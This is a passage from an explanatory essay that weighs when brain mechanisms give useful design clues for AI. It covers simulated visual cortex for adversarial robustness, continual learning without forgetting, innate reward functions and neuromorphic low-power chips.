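The case for biology is stronger in a 2020 experiment by Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques, DiCarlo and colleagues. They wanted networks that could still recognise an object in an altered picture. The alteration may be ordinary, such as blur, snow or poor contrast, or an adversarial attack, in which a computer works out the tiny changes most likely to cause a mistake.

Attacks work because many tiny changes add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, and sums the results. If an attacker moved every number by 1/255 of its range in whichever direction raises the output, nobody would notice the difference, but the output would rise by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9.

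Dapello and colleagues found that existing networks that better predicted neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys also resisted attacks better. To test whether the resemblance caused the resistance, they replaced the first layer of several standard networks with a fixed model of this part of the brain and trained only the later layers. The model's edge-detecting filters had sizes and angles drawn from measurements of real neurons, and its units behaved like Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. It also added random noise that grew with a unit's response, as it does in neurons.

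The table gives approximate ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with and without the simulated cortex, and for the same network trained with two plain engineering methods.

| Version of the network | Attacked pictures | Ordinary corruptions | Average of the two | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16% | 39% | 28% | 76% |
| With the simulated cortex | 51% | 40% | 46% | 72% |
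| Trained on attacked pictures | 52% | 32% | 42% | 62% |
| Trained on specially chosen noise and restyled pictures | 17% | 53% | 35% | 74% |

The simulated cortex had the best average without training on any attacked pictures. But nearly all of its improvement was in resisting attacks. On ordinary corruptions it gained about one point, while training with noise gained about 14.

Dapello and colleagues removed or altered the parts of their simulated cortex one at a time and found that each contributed to its overall robustness. The noise was especially important against attacks. Noise can make a network seem more robust than it is by interfering with the program that computes the attack, so they had that program average over repeated runs. Their result is more credible than the evidence for HRM's modules because they tested the brain-inspired part separately from the rest of the network.

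Noise can work as a defence without imitating biology, however. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter added ordinary random noise to many copies of a picture and took a network's most common answer. For 49% of ImageNet test pictures, they could guarantee a correct answer against any attack up to a certain size. Their method is slow because it needs so many copies, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee, which the simulated cortex lacks.

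In 2021, Avinash Baidya and colleagues, including Dapello and Marques, described the original gain on ordinary corruptions as small. They combined several networks with different versions of the simulated cortex and beat the plain network by 38% on average, though they admitted that such a combination is hardly plausible as biology. In 2024, Lucas Piper, Arlindo Oliveira and Marques added a simulation of the retina and its pathway to the cortex. They reported a relative gain of 18.5% on corrupted pictures and a small loss on clean ones.

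A brain-like network may also owe its robustness to a simpler property. Zhe Li and colleagues studied networks that earlier researchers had trained to resemble the mouse visual cortex. In 2023 they reported that these networks, like other robust networks with no connection to neuroscience, relied more on a picture's coarse features than on its fine detail. Simply blurring pictures before recognition gave some protection against both attacks and corruptions. The networks they studied differed from Dapello's, but the finding suggests that every such project should include an ablation that replaces the simulated brain area with a plain blur.

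Larger plain systems have since far surpassed the 2020 results. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared 90 people with a wide range of networks on distorted and restyled pictures shown very briefly. The best networks, some trained on up to a billion images, did better than people on most of the tests, although they made different mistakes. By 2023, Chang Liu and colleagues had trained a large transformer on attacked pictures, and it remained nearly 60% accurate under stronger attacks than Dapello's.

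### Which claims survived

The narrowest claim held up best. Dapello and colleagues said that a specified model of one brain area would make a specified kind of network harder to fool, and their experiments support this. The broader claim that imitating the visual cortex is the best route to robust vision is not supported, because plain methods handled corrupted images better in 2020 and later resisted attacks better too.

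When researchers replaced HRM's separate planning and working modules, the results contradicted the claim that reasoning benefits from them. The more general idea that some parts of a network's state should change slowly is still used in a design without separate modules, and so is the outer loop. Both are useful whether or not the cortex works that way.

Children show that language can be learned from the number of words they hear, and BabyLM models trained on about that many have come close to people on one set of grammar tests, though with far more repetition. Copying the order in which children meet those words helped very little. Most of the improvement came from new architectures and training objectives, which entrants could test directly on the task.

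## When a brain mechanism is a useful clue

Engineers don't have time to test every possible design, so they need reasons to try some before others. A fact about the brain can serve as a clue to which designs to try first. Because the clue only narrows the search, it can be useful without being right every time, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out how often it has to be right.

### The value of a hint

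Suppose that a machine has 1,000 possible designs and exactly one works. Engineers who try them in random order will need about 500 trials on average. Then a neuroscientist suggests that the working design is one of a particular 100, and the engineers try those first. If the suggestion is right, they will need about 50 trials on average. If it is wrong, they will spend 100 trials on those designs and then about 450 on the other 900, or about 550 in all.

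| Chance that the hint is right | Average number of trials | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 550 | −50 |
| 10% | 500 | 0 |
| 30% | 400 | 100 |
| 60% | 250 | 250 |
| 100% | 50 | 450 |

If the hint has a 10% chance of being right, it saves no trials, because 100 designs picked at random would also have a 10% chance of including the one that works. At 30%, it saves about 100 trials, so it is worth getting only if getting it takes fewer resources than running those trials.

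More generally, if there are N designs and the hint points to a fraction f of them with a chance p of being right, it saves about N(p − f)/2 trials. A vague hint therefore has to be right more often than a precise one to be useful. Advice to make a machine "more like the brain" might point to half of 1,000 designs. If it had a 30% chance of being right, following it would add about 100 trials.

The example simplifies real research, in which most designs work a little and engineers can use the better ones to decide what to try next. Engineers who learn from partial successes need fewer trials even without a hint, so a hint saves them fewer trials.

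### When trials become cheap

A real search shows how much work engineers can save without any hint. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, compared 90 combinations of methods for stopping a language model from forgetting. Training every combination on all 100 tasks would have taken 9,000 rounds. Instead, they trained all 90 on ten tasks, then continued with the best 45 up to 20 tasks, the best 23 up to 50 and the best ten up to 100. If each remaining combination resumed from where it had stopped, this took 2,540 rounds, 72% fewer. In the made-up example, a hint with a 30% chance of being right saves only 20%. The shortcut could have discarded the best combination early, but the rankings after ten tasks agreed closely with those after 100.

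AI systems that design and run experiments could make trials much cheaper. If a trial costs $10,000 in salaries and computing, a hint from neuroscience that saves 100 trials is worth $1 million. If an AI system can run the same trial for $100, the hint is worth only $10,000, although the research behind it may cost as much as before. Faster trials would also reduce the time the hint saves. At one trial a week, a search of 500 trials takes almost ten years, and the hint shortens it by about two. At 50 trials a week, the search takes ten weeks without the hint, which is less time than most animal experiments need.

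On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Marblestone estimated that a concentrated effort to map the entire brains of a mouse and several other mammals, and part of a human brain, would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. To recover $1 billion through AI research alone, the maps would have to save researchers 100,000 trials at $10,000 each, or 10 million trials at $100 each. The maps would also benefit medicine, so savings in AI research would not have to cover the whole cost. Marblestone accepts that the maps would make little difference to AI if events follow *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. He guesses that the decisive advances are more like ten years away.

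Some hints remain useful as trials get cheaper, because engineers can then take on problems with far more possible designs. With a million designs instead of 1,000, a hint that points to a tenth of them and has a 30% chance of being right saves 100,000 trials on average. AI could also make neuroscience cheaper, as software that traces neurons already does.

### Six conditions

The history of AI suggests that a brain mechanism is most likely to repay the cost of studying it under these conditions:

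1. Brains do the task well and machines do not.
2. More data or computation cannot cheaply fill the gap.
3. Researchers know the mechanism as a procedure and not only as anatomy.
4. It answers the problem itself, not the limits of living cells.
5. It works apart from the rest of the brain.
6. Engineers can test it by ablation.

A brain mechanism can give engineers a hint that shortens their search for a design, but the hint saves little if machines already do the task or will after a larger training run. The hint is more likely to be right if engineers know the procedure the brain uses, and know that it suits the problem and works on its own. Engineers can use ablation to decide when to drop the hint, by removing the mechanism from their system and checking whether performance falls.

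Convolution met all six conditions when engineers adopted it in the 1980s. It no longer clearly meets the condition about data, since image networks without it do as well when they train on enough photographs. Whether a mechanism is a useful clue therefore depends on when you ask. Learning from reward was easy to borrow because psychologists had already written it as an equation. Similarly, the Wright brothers understood what twisting a wing would do, whereas Ader had copied the shape of a bat's wing without its method of control. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's designers knew that some areas of the cortex work more slowly than others, but not what procedure those areas follow. The BabyLM entrants who trained their models on simple speech first may have copied something that helps only a brain that is still growing.

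A brain mechanism is less useful to engineers when machines can already do the same job, as proposed replacements for backpropagation show. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) surveys several learning rules that a brain could more plausibly carry out. One sends errors back through connections that match the forward ones only in sign, positive or negative. It came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some tests. This result is interesting to neuroscientists, but an engineer who already has backpropagation gains little from a rule that is almost as accurate.

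Copying a brain feature that exists because of living cells can do an artificial network no harm without improving it. Most neurons either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit them all, while a unit in an artificial network can excite some units and inhibit others. Etter reports that networks with the neurons' restriction can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones if the inhibition is suitably arranged. They don't learn better, so engineers have no reason to adopt the restriction.

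The condition about living cells has at least one exception. Neurons are noisy partly because of what they are made of, yet noise copied from neurons was especially important in helping the simulated visual cortex resist attacks. Failing this condition is therefore a reason to doubt that a mechanism is a useful clue, but it doesn't rule the mechanism out. The other cases here can't independently confirm the list of conditions, because they helped to suggest it.

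### Hunches about what is missing

The chance that a hint is right is usually an expert's estimate, so it matters how accurate such estimates have been. The neuroscientists' best argument is that today's AI systems lack abilities that every healthy brain has. Fellous and colleagues point out that brains learn on very little power, and that people update their memories every day with little harm to older ones, whereas attempts to make language models learn continually have damaged their earlier knowledge. If engineers have tried and failed to solve these problems, the brain is an obvious place to look for solutions, because it is the only system that has solved them.

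Etter adds that most breakthroughs in AI have been at least partly inspired by the brain, and suggests that failed attempts to copy it often reflect how little researchers understand about it. That may be true of particular failures, but it is too convenient as a general rule, because successes would then be evidence for copying the brain while failures could never be evidence against it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who trained in physics and computational neuroscience, also once thought that something important was missing. In 2015 his team was working on next-word suggestions for phone keyboards, and neither he nor anyone he knew thought that predicting words would lead to general intelligence. He told MIT's Poggio Lab that he had expected "magical regularizers", special structures that would steer a network towards the right solutions. According to a digest of his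 essay in *Nature*, *What is the future of intelligence?*, he now thinks those views were "tinged with snobbery".

He changed his mind in 2021, after late-night conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model. It could explain a joke, write a short program that was not in its training data and use a term he had just defined. He thought that getting from there to general intelligence would take only more scale and adjustment. He concludes that "it really has been just a scale game". In his opinion, the transformer has no special ingredient and just happens to suit training on many chips at once. Very large networks of other kinds behave in much the same way, though less efficiently.

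Agüera y Arcas knew both fields well, and most of his colleagues agreed with him, but they were wrong about what language would require. This is strong evidence that even confident hunches from informed people deserve limited trust, including any current hunch that a particular brain mechanism is the missing piece.

Although he no longer claims that general intelligence needs a secret from the brain, he still thinks brain research could help with particular problems. He told the Poggio Lab that there are things nobody understands about brains "that would be very helpful to our models", such as long-term memory. Some researchers had hoped to provide it by lengthening the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Today's windows hold roughly the whole of *The Lord of the Rings*, far more than a person can keep in mind. But he says that models do worse as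 the window fills up, because they still follow instructions that the user has withdrawn and don't keep track of the order in which things changed.

Judged by the evidence so far, three current proposals compare as follows.

| Condition | Learning without forgetting | Innate rewards | Brain-like chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains do it well, machines do not | Yes | Partly | In training, but less clearly in use |
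| Data or computation can't cheaply fill the gap | Uncertain | No for language, uncertain elsewhere | No in data centres, perhaps in small devices |
| Known as a procedure | Partly | No | Yes for spikes, no for learning |
| Answers the problem, not the limits of cells | Mostly | Partly | Doubtful for spikes |
| Works apart from the rest of the brain | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Testable by ablation | Yes | Yes, but hardly tested | Yes, but often confounded |

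### Learning without forgetting

Training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. People forget too, but they rarely lose the ability to add because they learned Spanish.

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy based on synaptic consolidation, the process by which a brain makes some connections harder to change. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its connections grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things. The DeepMind method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. Training on the new task then reduces

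L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network has two weights, 1 and 0, and the old task depends only on the first weight being 1. The new task needs the two weights to add up to 3. Ordinary training raises both equally, to 2 and 1, which solves the new task and ruins the old one. If a penalty protects the first weight, training leaves it at 1 and raises the second to 2, and the network can do both tasks.

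Protecting weights becomes harder as tasks accumulate, since eventually most weights matter to some task. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi suggested in 2016 that connections in the brain reduce this problem by changing at several speeds. In their model, a connection resembles a row of beakers joined by narrow tubes. The level in the first beaker is the connection's present strength. An experience adds or removes liquid there, and the change spreads slowly to larger beakers further along. The effect of a single experience soon fades, but repetition changes the levels in the distant beakers, which then pull the first back to its old level after a disturbance. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues put such connections into a reinforcement-learning program in 2018 and found that it forgot less when it switched between simple tasks.

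Researchers are now applying similar ideas to language models. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) proposes what it calls a theoretical design for memories that change at several speeds. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) is based on the two stages in which brains are thought to store memories. New memories first stabilise soon after learning, while the animal is awake. Then, during sleep, the brain replays recent activity and reorganises it for longer storage.

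Zhang and colleagues tested how well several of the older methods work on language models. They trained a model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one set after another, and did not let it keep earlier examples. At the end they asked it the same questions again. With no protection it answered 1.2% correctly, averaged over three collections of tasks, and the best single method raised this to 8.1%. A combination of four methods reached 34.9%:

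- Replay: before each new set, a copy of the model wrote 300 imitations of its earlier training material, and the model practised on them.
- Self-distillation: the model's predictions on the new material had to stay close to those it made before training on that set.
- Weight protection: as in elastic weight consolidation, training penalised changes to important weights.
- Merged low-rank updates: for each set, training adjusted two thin tables of numbers and then added their product permanently to the model's weights.

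The low-rank updates limit how much each set can change by building the change from two small tables of numbers. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million numbers, while tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 have only 16,000 in total. Low-rank updates came from engineers who wanted cheaper training. These updates and replay produced the largest gains, and using both added more than the sum of their separate gains.

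That interaction shows a weakness in testing by ablation. An engineer who tries a brain mechanism alone may reject it even though it would have helped when combined with something else. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the methods together as well as separately, which takes many more trials.

A model that answers 34.9% correctly has still lost nearly two-thirds of what it was trained on. However, one of the three collections consisted of 10,000 random pairings of symbols, which few people could memorise either. The test shows which methods best protect a network's memory, but it doesn't measure how far machines are behind people.

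Engineers can also avoid the problem by storing old training data and reusing it. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training language models on new text while mixing in some of the old text and adjusting how much each training step changed the model. The models performed as well as ones retrained from scratch on all the text, and training them took much less computation. Fellous and colleagues' claim that continual learning degrades a model is therefore too general, at least for a company that can store its old data. Animals have no exact recordings of their past to train on, so replay in sleep may partly compensate for a limit that data centres don't have.

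*DYNA* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores new facts in a separate network of linked entries that the model can consult, so new facts do not overwrite the original training. This suits facts such as a customer's new address. It is less obviously suited to skills, such as a lawyer's growing sense of which arguments a certain judge will accept, because someone would have to put the skill into retrievable entries.

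Of the three proposals, learning without forgetting meets the most conditions. Its main weakness is that the exact rule by which brains change their connections is still unknown, according to Etter. Elastic weight consolidation borrowed only the general idea that some connections should become harder to change.

### Innate rewards

Marblestone thinks that the brain's reward functions are the key to its abilities. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered networks and learning rules, but that training signals remain "deeply underexplored". A language model learns mostly from its errors in predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have given brains many rewards that become active at different ages and direct an animal towards what it needs to learn. For example, babies attend to faces and voices, and young squirrels attend to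 acorns.

He bases much of this on Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with little knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives that evolution has largely fixed. It sends the signals from which the learning subsystem learns.

The difficulty is to explain how an inherited drive can respond to something that evolution never met. Marblestone would be ashamed to misdescribe LeCun's theories, but no gene refers to LeCun. Byrnes proposes a solution that works roughly as follows:

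1. The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. It makes a child flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the skin.
2. A group of cells in the learning subsystem receives signals from the rest of that subsystem and learns to predict the flinch.
3. Cells that respond to the idea of a spider turn out to be good predictors, so their connections to this group grow stronger.
4. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the idea, and the prediction triggers fear even though the child has seen nothing.

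Byrnes calls such groups Thought Assessors and suspects there are hundreds or thousands of them. The scheme would fit in a genome, because genes need to specify only the simple triggers and a way of learning to predict them. If it also explains why children learn from so few words, it would be a clue to how to reach the efficiency that Flapping Airplanes hopes for.

Dopamine cells in young songbirds signal whether a note came closer to an adult tutor's song, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews new atlases of the mouse brain and reports that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex repeats a much smaller set. Chen and Macosko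 think that a general learning machine can grow by adding copies of the same parts, but that each inborn drive needs its own circuits.

The atlases fit Byrnes's theory but don't test it strongly. Swallowing and breathing also need specialised circuits, so a great variety of cells deep in the brain would not be surprising even if Thought Assessors did not exist. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring their division of the brain, so their paper is not an independent discovery of it. The paper had not been peer reviewed when they posted it.

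More importantly for engineers, a count of cell types describes anatomy, not an algorithm they could implement. Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem "still largely unmapped", and Marblestone admits that Byrnes's hypotheses are not fully worked out as biology or as algorithms. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes the brain's method as a "yet-to-be-invented" form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a model of its world. Engineers can't build that method into a machine yet, though following the clue might help someone invent it.

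Meanwhile, much simpler rewards have worked well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a language model it had trained further by rewarding correct answers and a required format. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Marblestone finds it strange that this kind of training works, because it gives every step of a successful answer the same credit and has no running estimate of how well the attempt is going. Even early programs that played Atari games had such an estimate.

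For tasks without a definite right answer, companies ask people which of two replies they prefer and train a second model to predict their preferences. Chen and Macosko see this as a late and crude replacement for the many drives that shape an animal from birth. They note that this method often lowers a model's scores on some tests while making it more useful to people.

Adding another kind of reward can help a program learn when success is rare. Players of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* must do many things correctly before they earn any points, and programs trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost nothing. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI added a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and their program beat the average human score. They needed the general idea of curiosity but didn't need to know which cells in the hypothalamus produce it.

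Curiosity was easy to add because a program can calculate how unfamiliar a screen is. But many of the drives in Byrnes's theory depend on a body, inborn senses and years with other people, so they may not work apart from the rest of the brain. An engineer could still test one of these drives by giving a simulated child an inborn interest in faces, training a second one without it and comparing how much experience each needed. Neither Marblestone's essay nor Chen and Macosko's review reports such a test.

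Marblestone also accepts that language models learned language without the eye contact and social instincts that human infants may need, which limits what his proposal can do for performance. He says that Byrnes expects a machine to need far fewer innate drives to be capable than to be kind. On this view, the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to learn how people come to care about one another, so that builders can give machines similar motives. That might be very valuable, but it is a different aim from matching human performance on a cognitive task.

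### Spikes and low-power chips

Neuromorphic hardware imitates how nervous systems process signals. Fellous and colleagues trace the approach to Carver Mead's work in the 1980s and hope it will bring AI to devices such as glasses and phones. They argue that language models use so much power partly because digital computers have to simulate them, whereas a brain computes directly with the physics of its own parts.

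One of the two main features engineers have borrowed from the brain is storing information in the same connections that process it. An ordinary computer keeps moving numbers between memory and processor, which uses much more energy than the arithmetic. On chips that Mark Horowitz of Stanford described in 2014, one multiplication used about 4 picojoules, while fetching a number from external memory used about 640. Placing memory beside the processor can therefore save far more energy than improving the arithmetic.

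The other feature is the spike, a neuron's brief pulse. Neurons are silent most of the time, and a chip that imitates them can save energy by doing nothing between spikes. Suppose 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary network does a million multiplications to pass on their outputs. If only 2% of the units fire at each time step, a spiking chip does 20,000 additions per step. But a single spike carries very little information. If the network needs 50 steps to convey the same values, it does a million additions, and the only remaining saving comes from adding instead of multiplying.

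In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip from Intel. In preliminary results, it was up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. They chose a model that avoids the large multiplications that transformers depend on, so both the model and the chip differed. Running the same model on both chips would have shown how much of the gain came from the chip.

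That same year, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that SpikingBrain, a language model with 7 billion weights, began replying to a 4-million-token text more than 100 times faster than a standard model. Most of that gain must have come from its simplified attention, which doesn't compare every token with every other. The model ran on conventional graphics chips, so the result is little evidence of how much energy spiking hardware would save.

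Keeping memory close to the processor has better support. IBM's NorthPole chip, described in 2023, recognised 25 times as many pictures per joule as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. It ran an ordinary network without spikes. But each NorthPole chip holds only about 200 megabytes, so storing the largest Llama 3.1 model at half a byte per weight would take about 1,000 of them.

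Neurons may well use spikes because of the limits of living cells. A smoothly varying voltage fades as it travels along a nerve fibre, while a pulse is renewed along the way and arrives intact. By contrast, a wire on a chip can carry an exact number. Fellous and colleagues list as an open question whether binary spikes still make sense in brain-inspired AI. Marblestone has a similar view of much of the chemistry inside neurons. To change one connection, a cell may have to send signals to its nucleus and back, whereas a computer only has to change a number.

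Ordinary engineering has also made AI much more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Like a brain, it leaves most of its parts inactive at any moment, but it does so without spikes. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier.

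Google reports that the median request to its AI system uses 0.24 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, and many people would take longer to write a useful reply. The comparison is rough, because Google measured its own system and hard problems take far more energy than the median request. Still, it suggests that the brain's great advantage in power is mainly in learning. Neuromorphic engineers have the least to copy there, since nobody knows the brain's learning rule.

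A chip that does the same calculations on less power raises a machine's score only if power was the limit. A company can usually buy more electricity for a data centre, but smart glasses have a tiny battery and are uncomfortable when hot, so a capable model might run on them only with a low-power chip.
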